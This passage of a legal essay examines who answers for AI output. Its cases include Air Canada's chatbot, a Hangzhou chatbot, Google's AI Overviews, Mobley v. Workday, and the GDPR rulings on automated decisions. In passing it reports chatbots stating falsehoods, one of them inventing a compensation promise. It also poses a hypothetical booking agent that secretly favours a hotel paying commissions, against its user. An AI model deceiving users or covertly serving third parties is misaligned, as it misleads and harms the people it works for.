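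Under the model law, no one can challenge a contract solely because no human reviewed what the software did. The parties can agree on how to attribute the software's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. When it is unclear who that is, the guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. An action can be attributed to the user even if they did not know about it, and a surprising result alone is not a reason to deny attribution.

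UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The model law's article on validity refers to a system's "actions" and never its "decisions", because the drafters did not want to imply that software has a will. Attribution under the model law identifies the person behind an output, and other law determines that person's liability.

The drafters considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software made the contract. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. They left the rule out because national laws differ so much, and judges must decide the question case by case.

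They did include an optional article on surprises. Under it, a party cannot rely on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. This would help the café owner. The café might never have ordered more than 2,000 cups at once, and a court could decide that the wholesaler should have known from its records that something was wrong. The article would probably not have settled the dispute over the Quoine trades. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but the parties would still have disagreed about what B2C2 should have known while its staff were asleep.

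Businesses can also agree that the optional article will not apply to them. An online marketplace could therefore exclude the protection in its standard terms, which the café owner might well have accepted without reading. Leaving aside consumer law and rules on unfair terms, the safeguard is weakest where one side writes the contract.

### When a chatbot makes a statement

A statement can cause harm without anyone accepting it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline's actual policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia,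 which hears small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The much-quoted phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's description of what this argument implied about the chatbot. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just one part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, it had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

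Agency law would not have helped Air Canada either, because an airline would normally be liable for what a human help-desk employee told customers about fares. Air Canada's argument could work only if the chatbot were a legal person acting independently of the airline, and no legal system has recognised a chatbot as a legal person.

Two American cases that DeMott discusses help show when someone dealing with a company may believe what its representative says. In 1917, a court held the record company Thomas A. Edison, Inc. to contracts that its legal agent had made with singers, although he lacked authority to offer them unconditional pay. The singers did not know this and had no reason to doubt him, because such pay was normal in the music business. In 2006, another court refused to bind a company to a man's purchase of railcars, because the company had only given him an email address at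 its domain, which did not show that he could make a purchase of that size. The doctrine in these cases, apparent authority, does not formally apply to software, but the same common sense applies to chatbots. A customer can reasonably expect an airline's chatbot to give correct information about the airline's fares.

Users have less reason to expect a general-purpose chatbot to commit its developer to paying large sums. In 2025, a Chinese user named Liang asked one about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. Sixth Tone reports that the chatbot kept repeating the claim after Liang challenged it. When he produced proof, it generated a promise of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan.

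The court rejected the claim. It held that the AI could not make the promise itself because it lacked "civil subject status", the Chinese equivalent of legal personality. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the promise was not the provider's either. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the provider had not authorised the AI to make binding promises.

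The remaining issue was the false information about the campus. The court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the provider was at fault and that he had suffered harm. The lawyers Song and Wang explain that the provider had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users that answers might be wrong. They date the ruling to December 2025, while Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed.

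The court in Hangzhou and the tribunal in British Columbia both refused to treat a chatbot as a person, but with opposite results. In British Columbia, the refusal defeated the airline's defence because it left only the airline to answer for the chatbot's statement. In Hangzhou, it helped the company because the promise appeared to come only from the chatbot, which could not make one. Denying that software is a person therefore does not settle whether its statements count as those of the company that runs it.

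The Hangzhou ruling on the promise still seems right. The provider had put the chatbot online to answer questions, not to negotiate compensation, and a user who had just proved the chatbot wrong had little reason to trust its next statement. The model law's attribution rule, which depends on the purpose for which someone uses the system, would probably give the same result. The reasoning would be much less convincing if the provider had deployed the chatbot to settle complaints.

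### Google's own words

A German court went further than either of these decisions in treating AI output as a company's own statement. In January 2026 somebody typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, which suggested adding the German word for "scam". Above the ordinary results, Google displayed an "AI Overview", a summary written by a language model. The summary began with a yes, connected the publisher with dubious practices and subscription traps, and advised readers on how to protect themselves. The model had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made the connection, and the summary's leading source, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

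Google argued that it was a search engine automatically displaying other people's information. German courts have long protected search engines on that basis, generally requiring them to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Google also argued that sensible users know they must check AI answers and can follow the links to do so.

In LG München I (2026), dated 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I rejected these arguments and treated the summary as Google's own statement. The summary had its own wording and structure and made accusations that appeared in none of the sources. Google alone could influence the algorithms, and it could compare a summary with its source pages without contacting their authors. On the point that users could check the links, the court observed that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if nobody could rely on the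 summary.

The court was also worried that nobody would be held responsible for the accusations. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a company could be seriously damaged by a summary that took some investigation to prove false, and have no one to sue.

The judgment describes the AI as processing search results independently and making its own statements, which sounds like agent framing. But this independence counted against Google, because the further a summary departs from other people's pages, the less it resembles a search result. The ruling suggests that a defendant may not be able to distance itself from harm by pointing to its software's autonomy.

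The court banned Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Because the publisher sought an injunction, it did not have to prove that Google had been careless, whereas Moffatt and Liang sought money and had to show fault. The decision is provisional. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 12 June 2026).

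Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case about AI Overviews that pointed shoppers to cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. It held that Google was not using the trademarks for its own commercial communication, partly because the text reflected the ordinary search results and included a link for each statement. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) considers the decisions compatible because both depend on whether a user would see the output as a presentation of search results or as the provider's own message. The Berlin ruling is weak evidence about false accusations because it addressed a different legal question. Together, the cases still suggest that a search company can lower its risk by keeping summaries close to their sources.

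### Making software a legal agent

Some scholars would let sufficiently sophisticated software be a legal agent without making it a full legal person. Their best argument is that this would be fairer to users. A legal agent binds its principal only within its actual or apparent authority, so if the café's AI were a legal agent, the owner could argue that an order for 20,000 cups exceeded its authority. If the AI is treated as a tool, the owner seems to be responsible for every mistake it makes.

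The gain is smaller than it seems, because the doctrine of mistake already protects the owner in clear cases and the model law's optional article would extend that protection to more cases. Under agency law, a legal agent who claims authority it lacks usually has to compensate the outsider for the loss. Software has no money, so releasing the owner would leave the wholesaler with the cost of cups it cannot sell. The owner chose the AI agent and could have set a spending limit, which is a good reason to leave most of the risk with the owner, except for errors the wholesaler should have noticed.

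### Electronic persons

Legal personality goes further than agency, since a legal person can own property, make contracts for itself and be liable in its own name. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as one long-term option among several, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

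Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) replied in *Of, for, and by the People* that a legislature could make software a legal person, but that doing so would be a bad idea. Companies are legal persons without being conscious, and the law can give an entity some rights and duties and withhold others. They objected because of the liability shield that Desai and Riedl also fear, and because an electronic person that violated somebody's rights might have no assets to seize and punishment might not deter it.

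Suppose a delivery robot with €1 million of insurance causes €3 million of damage. If the robot is an electronic person and is solely liable, the victims recover €1 million. If the company operating it is also liable, they can claim the other €2 million from the company. When the company remains fully liable, making the robot a person adds nothing to what the victims can collect.

Supporters can answer that victims sometimes cannot find the operator, or cannot prove that anyone was careless. But an insurance requirement or a compensation fund would solve both problems without legal personality. Manufacturers or operators would have to provide the money in either case, because a robot has only what somebody gives it. In its October 2020 recommendations on liability for AI, the European Parliament took a similar view and no longer saw any need to give AI systems legal personality.

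In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), Simon Chesterman distinguishes two kinds of argument for making AI systems legal persons. Some people want this for practical reasons, such as having somebody to hold responsible. Others assume that AI systems deserve personality as they become more like human beings. Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could create a new category of person, but that neither argument shows they should. He also warns that businesses would have an incentive to transfer their risks to electronic persons. The second argument would need evidence about the interests of AI systems, and that evidence has little to do with who should pay for losses they cause.

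Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that existing company law may already allow much of what legislators are debating. Somebody could set up a limited liability company, adopt an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program determines, and then resign as its only member. The company would still be a legal person, able to own property and sign contracts, with the program in control. Under the uniform act on which many American states base their rules, a company ordinarily dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. A court might well refuse to accept the arrangement.

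The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah tried to settle the question in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively by passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals and parts of the natural environment. The laws prevent courts in those states from treating a chatbot as a separate person, which courts were not doing anyway. They would probably not stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is a company, which the program merely controls. They also do not determine who pays when software causes harm.

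### Loyalty without personality

Agency law may be more useful as a list of problems, which is how Kolt uses it, than as a legal status for software. Someone who delegates a task to another person usually knows less than that person about how the work is going, has to leave some choices open, and worries about whose interests the other is serving. The user of an AI agent has the same problems. Desai and Riedl's objection that software cannot consent does not affect this use of agency law, since a legislator can copy a duty from it without pretending that the software consented.

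The usual solutions transfer less well. Employers pay bonuses, supervise work and sue or dismiss people who betray them. Kolt doubts that these methods would work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at great speed and scale. A café owner cannot offer the AI agent a commission for careful ordering, and reading a record of everything it did overnight could take longer than ordering the cups without it.

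The clearest gap in current law concerns loyalty. Suppose an AI agent books a traveller into an expensive hotel because the hotel pays the AI agent's vendor a commission. The rules on automated contracts bind the traveller to the hotel, and UNCITRAL's model law deliberately does not cover the relationship between users and their software providers. A human travel agent acting for the traveller would ordinarily owe a duty of loyalty and have to disclose the commission. The AI agent's vendor can say that it only sold a tool, and the traveller would have to seek a remedy under the contract or consumer protection law.

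Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act is meant to address this gap with a duty of loyalty to the user. Even if software cannot owe a duty, this one can be treated as a product standard that would require the vendor to supply software that does not secretly favour other companies. Read this way, the bill does not require software to have legal personality, and the laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah would not conflict with it.

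It is hard to define what loyalty requires of an AI agent, because the agent works under instructions from its model developer and vendor as well as its user. Some of those, such as an instruction not to help with fraud, ought to override the user's wishes. The user may also be more than one person. If a company gives its staff an AI agent for booking business trips, an employee may want the convenient flight while the company wants the cheap one. A human travel agent would know which of them was the client, but with an AI agent, the law or the contract would have to specify this before anyone could judge whether the software had been disloyal.

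## Hiring software vendors as the employer's legal agent

A company that sells hiring software can be an employer's legal agent, although the software itself cannot. The main US federal statutes against employment discrimination are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex among other characteristics, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act. All three define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. If a vendor counts as the employer's legal agent, a rejected applicant can sue the vendor as though it were the employer, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

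Derek Mobley is testing this idea in court against Workday, a Californian company whose software many employers use to receive and screen job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejected him for a job with the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

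The remaining claims allege disparate impact, which is discrimination through a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group. Mobley has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that the practice caused the disparity, but he does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate.

### Screening applicants is not finding them

Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency, a category that the statutes regulate separately. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace (2024) explains that the complaint did not make clear whether the software screened people by the employers' criteria, by Workday's own algorithms or by both. Lin allowed Mobley to amend the complaint, and he added the argument that Workday was the employers' legal agent.

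In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued on 12 July, Judge Lin rejected for good the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but let the theory that it was the employers' agent proceed. Under the statutes, an employment agency procures workers for employers, meaning that it finds them. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and came across Workday's software only after he had decided to apply. Judge Lin also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool disadvantages a group is not the same as intending it to.

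### The function the employer hands over

Judge Lin applied a test from older decisions, under which a third party can be liable as an employer when the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Choosing whom to reject and whom to interview is plainly such a function, since the statutes forbid employers to "refuse to hire" people on prohibited grounds. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated this function to Workday. Judge Lin found the allegation plausible and let the claim continue.

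On this reasoning, the employers are the principals and Workday, the company, is their legal agent. Judge Lin's conclusion concerned Workday, although she wrote at one point of delegating functions to "an automated agent", which might suggest that the software itself is the legal agent. The software matters as the means by which Workday does the work. She asked only what work the employer had handed over, not whether people or programs performed it.

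She illustrated this with a 1982 appeals court decision about a company that administered retirement benefits for an employer. The company used mortality tables that produced higher payments for men, and the court held it liable as the employer's legal agent without considering how it did the calculations. Judge Lin observed that if Workday were right, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

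At the hearing she had also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that an employer who knew nothing about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed that without agency liability, nobody would be liable. The Munich court had a similar worry about the accusations in Google's AI summaries, and in both cases the judges preferred a reading of the law under which somebody could be sued.

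Workday relied mainly on *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that individual supervisors are not liable as their employer's agents. Judge Lin read it narrowly. The Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, whereas Workday is a large company. The Ninth Circuit had also thought that employers controlled their staff closely enough for suing supervisors to add little, but Mobley did not allege that Workday's customers tightly controlled its tools.

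### Filters, scores and rankings

Many software vendors are not legal agents under this test. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in the decision. Mobley's case is different because he alleges that Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria in "a rote way". He says it recommended some candidates and rejected others using patterns it had learned from data.

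Real products can fall between these two descriptions. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to extract skills from an employer's job posting and an application, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The feature looks something like a filter because the employer wrote the posting, but the vendor decided which phrases on a CV count as a skill and how close a match has to be to count as "good". Those choices are probably enough to distinguish the feature from a spreadsheet.

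Mobley also alleged that Workday's Assessment Connector could detect that an employer disfavoured members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. This feature would be harder to classify because the software would be learning its criteria, but from the employer's own prejudice. Workday told the court that the connector only links customers to other companies' AI tools.

A rejection sent 55 minutes after a midnight application suggests that nobody read the application, but it does not indicate whose criteria the software applied. An employer's own rule against applicants without a required licence would reject them just as fast, and the vendor would not be responsible for that rule. Judge Lin considered the timing together with the number of rejections and the alleged bias in the training data, and that was enough for the claim to proceed at a stage when judges assume the plaintiff's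 facts are true. At trial, Mobley will have to show what the software did with the applications.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025), Judge Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim. Under the age statute, each person must opt in to join a collective action. Preliminary certification only allows the court to send potential members notice, and a plaintiff can obtain it with substantial allegations that a common policy affected them all.

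She wrote the spreadsheet distinction into the definition of the group, which covers applicants aged 40 or over whose applications Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened since 24 September 2020. The AI must have produced a result other than a recommendation, and either the employer must have received that result or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. The group excludes anyone whom an employer screened out using only its own criteria. On 29 July 2025 she added people scored by HiredScore, a business Workday had acquired in 2024. She postponed ruling on Workday's argument that HiredScore's features work differently.

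Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform during the period. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the Stanford Law Review's online edition, describes the collective as aggregating about that many "processed" applications. But the figure counts all rejections, including those of younger applicants and those by employers that had switched off the AI features. By November 2026, just over 15,000 people had joined the collective.

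Workday then tried to narrow the case. On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin rejected its argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. She dismissed the California claims, because the plaintiffs had not stated a connection to California, and one plaintiff's disability claim, but gave the plaintiffs a chance to fix both. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the order as "not much, carry on". The plaintiffs filed a new complaint three weeks after the order.

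The next dispute was over Workday's bias-testing data. On 29 May a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make the company hand it over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she held the data privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but for now the applicants cannot check this. If Workday relied on the same tests in its defence at trial, it would probably have to disclose them.

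On 22 June Judge Lin allowed the California claims to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the new complaint alleged that Workday designed and operated the tools at its California headquarters. This gave the claims enough connection to the state, even for applicants who live elsewhere. Judge Lin also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were, because the California Supreme Court had held in 2023 that a business acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring.

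She also restored the disability claim, in which the plaintiffs now alleged that software could infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She removed one plaintiff's new race claim and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, but only because the plaintiffs lacked permission to add them. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question about age claims to the Ninth Circuit.

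Workday's latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, ask Judge Lin to break up the age collective and refuse the broader class actions that the applicants want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data does not include it. The applicants' own statements describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Taken at face value, that comparison would badly hurt the applicants' case, although such statements are a crude measure of the software's effect. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

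Workday's best argument may come from the delegation test. If a vendor is a legal agent only when an employer has handed over the decision, its status could depend on how each employer's recruiters used the scores, and Workday says a court would have to decide this job by job. In 2025 Judge Lin treated the AI system as a common policy, regardless of how much weight each employer gave it. That was reasonable for deciding whether to send notices, but it will be harder to maintain if the evidence shows that some recruiters ignored the scores and others relied on them alone.

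| Question in *Mobley v. Workday* | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a vendor be liable as the employer's legal agent under federal law? | Judge Lin has ruled that it can. The Ninth Circuit has not considered her ruling. |
| Did employers delegate screening to Workday? | Undecided. The allegation is plausible enough to proceed. |
| Did the software disadvantage older, Black, female or disabled applicants? | Undecided. |
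| Can applicants use the age statute to claim disparate impact? | Judge Lin has ruled that they can. Two appeals courts elsewhere disagree. |
| Can the applicants sue together? | Provisionally for the age claim. Judge Lin will reconsider this in March 2027. |
| Can applicants outside California use its law? | The claims can proceed on the facts alleged. |

### What Workday tells judges and customers

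In its November filing, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. In 2025 it went further and told the court that it does not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" how likely applicants are to succeed in a role.

Judge Lin compared that last statement with Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". The complaint also quotes the site's offer to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Workday's more recent publicity uses more agent framing, presenting the company as a platform for managing "people, money, and agents".

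The slogan is weak evidence about a skills-matching feature that an employer switched on in 2021. Claims about screening matter more, because an employer that buys software to sort applicants has probably delegated the sorting. Chang suggests that applicants could cite vendors' promises to cut recruiters' screening time by a stated percentage.

Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot by describing it as something separate, but Workday has the opposite incentive. It needs its software to be seen as a tool, because a vendor that only carries out its customers' instructions is no more a legal agent than the maker of a spreadsheet. Describing the software as an agent may help sell it, but it also supports the plaintiff's case in court.

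### Whether the theory survives *Loper Bright*

For forty years, under the *Chevron* precedent, American courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best meaning themselves. Two months earlier, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, had filed a brief supporting Mobley. In January 2025, after a change of president, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

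Chang argues that none of this undermines the agency theory, because it never depended on the EEOC. Title VII does not define "agent". In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an undefined statutory term with a settled common-law meaning normally keeps that meaning. The court therefore needs only the ordinary law of agency, which requires consent and control. An employer consents when it signs the contract and uploads its vacancies. Workday consents by doing the work, which serves the employer's purposes.

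The control element of agency is difficult to establish because an employer cannot inspect a vendor's proprietary model or supervise it in real time. Chang responds that the legal test is whether the principal has a right of control, regardless of how often it uses that right. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override individual outcomes or cancel the contract. The employer gives up moment-to-moment screening but keeps the right to intervene, an arrangement Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion".

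Chang is right about deference. Judge Lin ruled two weeks after *Loper Bright* and relied on the words of the statutes and earlier cases. A better objection accepts Chang's method but disputes the result. A court can use the common law to decide who is an agent, but not whether the phrase "any agent" makes that agent itself liable. Workday argues that the phrase only makes employers liable for their agents' acts. Supervisors are ordinary legal agents, yet *Miller* holds that they are not personally liable. In the Ninth Circuit, then, the phrase cannot make every common-law agent an employer, and Judge Lin had to rely on the statute's purpose to distinguish Workday from a supervisor. A court that gave more weight to the text might not accept that distinction. Judge Lin held that Workday had forfeited its argument by raising it too late, but she also rejected it on the merits.

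Chang's answer on control also fits awkwardly with Judge Lin's answer to *Miller*. Judge Lin relied on the absence of any claim that Workday's customers tightly controlled its tools, whereas Chang needs them to control Workday enough for it to be their legal agent. Both positions can hold because agency requires much less control than employment does, but Workday will presumably argue that its customers' control does not fall between those two levels. In Mobley's favour, Judge Lin could cite three other federal appeals courts for the principle that an employer's agent may itself be liable, although only the court in the retirement benefits case held an outside company liable. Chang also argues that Judge Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers independently reached the same conclusion, but this is less persuasive because the lawyers are advocates and the regulators finished their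 rules after her ruling.

*Loper Bright* is more dangerous for the age claim. Judge Lin relied partly on a 2017 decision by another judge in her district that lets applicants, as well as employees, claim disparate impact under the age statute. Workday argues that this decision rested on deference to the EEOC and so is no longer good law. Judge Lin disagreed, but the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had already interpreted the statute Workday's way. If the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court agreed with them, the 15,000 applicants would lose their collective claim even if Workday were a legal agent.

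### Credit reports and state laws

Lawyers for two applicants might challenge the same scoring software under different laws. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026 by lawyers including a former chair of the EEOC, the plaintiffs rely on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute. The federal act covers companies that assemble information about people and supply reports on them for decisions such as hiring. An employer must get the applicant's permission to use such a report, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can then dispute mistakes.

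Chang thinks the lawyers avoided the agency theory because Eightfold only makes recommendations for recruiters to review, and so has less influence on the decision than Workday allegedly does. They may also have preferred a simpler case, in which they need not prove that the software was biased or that any employer delegated a decision to it. They must still persuade the court that an AI-generated assessment of a candidate is the kind of report the act covers. Arguing that it only informs employers would not help Eightfold much, because that is what a reporting company does.

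California has since adopted rules close to the delegation test, which took effect in October 2025. They define an employer's agent as anyone who acts on the employer's behalf, directly or indirectly, to exercise a function that employers traditionally perform, and they expressly include work done wholly or partly through an automated decision system. For claims under California law, this largely settles whether delegating to software counts. An applicant still has to prove that the delegation took place and that discrimination followed.

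Colorado's legislature tried to regulate both companies before any harm occurred. Its 2024 AI act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. That approach resembles the EU's duties for hiring systems more than Title VII. In 2025, the legislature postponed the act's duties from February to the end of June 2026, while the governor and business groups pressed for a narrower law. The 2024 text is therefore an unreliable guide to what a Colorado employer must do now.

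Other laws concentrate on the employer. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. New York City requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for violations. The audits examine sex, race and ethnicity but need not cover age. Neither law settles whether the vendor is liable.

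### The shop manager's application

The 52-year-old applicant whom the retailer's software marked as rejected can sue the retailer without relying on agency law, because the retailer is the employer. She would need the delegation test only to sue the vendor, which would probably meet it. The retailer set the cut-off, which makes the software a little like a spreadsheet, but the vendor's instructions and scale produced the score. If the retailer had instead told the software to reject anyone who left school before 1995, the choice would have been the retailer's alone.

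The recruiter's click the next morning does not help the vendor much. Under Chang's rule for software that only recommends, the vendor is a legal agent if recruiters in practice approve whatever the software produces, and this recruiter approved the whole list without opening an application. The case against the vendor would be weaker if recruiters regularly read the rejected applications and reversed some of the rejections. The recruiter is unlikely to be personally liable under the federal statutes, at least in the western states where *Miller* applies. The developer of the underlying language model is probably not liable either, since the retailer delegated nothing to it and it did not know about the vacancy.

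Her greater difficulty is proof. Mobley could point to more than 100 rejections by many employers that used the same vendor, but she has only one rejection, and Judge Lin distinguished an earlier case in which the plaintiff could show only one dismissal. She would need the scores of many applicants and some indication of their ages, such as graduation years. If she lives in Chicago or Atlanta, which fall under the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, she could not use the federal age statute to claim disparate impact. If the vendor ran its software from California, she might be able to rely on that state's law instead under Judge Lin's June 2026 reasoning. None of the three federal discrimination statutes entitles her to see her score before she sues, so she may have to sue to learn whether she has a valid claim.

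## When a decision counts as automated under data protection law

If the retailer that rejected the shop manager's application were in the European Union, she could ask for her score without suing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 22 adds stricter rules for important decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement.

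Like Workday, a company challenged under Article 22 benefits from describing its software as a tool, because the article applies only to decisions made by software alone. The company will usually say that the software produced a warning or a score and that its staff made the decision.

### The conditions and the exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them "similarly significantly". Ending someone's contract has a legal effect. Rejecting a job application usually doesn't change the applicant's legal position, but the preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of what the article covers.

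An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

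Much depends on the word "necessary". In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to produce a shortlist. The retailer could argue the same, but its argument would be weak if it had received only 200 applications. Consent does little to help an employer either, since applicants who want the job can hardly refuse.

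In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that Article 22 in principle prohibits the decisions it covers. The person concerned does not have to object first, although the phrase "right not to be subject" might suggest otherwise.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, much as Workday says about its hiring software.

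The CJEU disagreed. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the term broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, calculating it is already an automated decision about the person.

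The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced it. Judge Lin and the Munich court had worried about similar gaps.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), whether a score can be a decision is less clear than the other conditions, and the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behave to find that it can. Under the ruling, SCHUFA's duties therefore depend on how its customers use the scores. If a bank treats the score as one consideration among many, the same calculation may fall outside Article 22. SCHUFA does not control this, but it could ask its customers about their practices or set conditions in its contracts.

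The ruling did not ban credit scoring, since SCHUFA could still rely on an exception. As Michalsons explains, the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether national law provides one. That court had already expressed doubts, because the German statute regulates how businesses use scores and not how agencies create them.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that only generate a score. But Article 22 of the GDPR binds controllers, the organisations that determine why and how to use personal data, so it covers a vendor of hiring software only if the vendor is a controller. SCHUFA was a controller in its own right. A vendor that scores applications purely on the retailer's instructions is only a processor, and the retailer is then responsible for both the score and the rejection. A vendor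 that also uses the applications for its own purposes, perhaps to improve its scoring model, would find it harder to deny that it is a controller too.

### What the company has to explain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal impossible to understand.

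An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought that CK needed far more, including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other scores calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. People must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and a company cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

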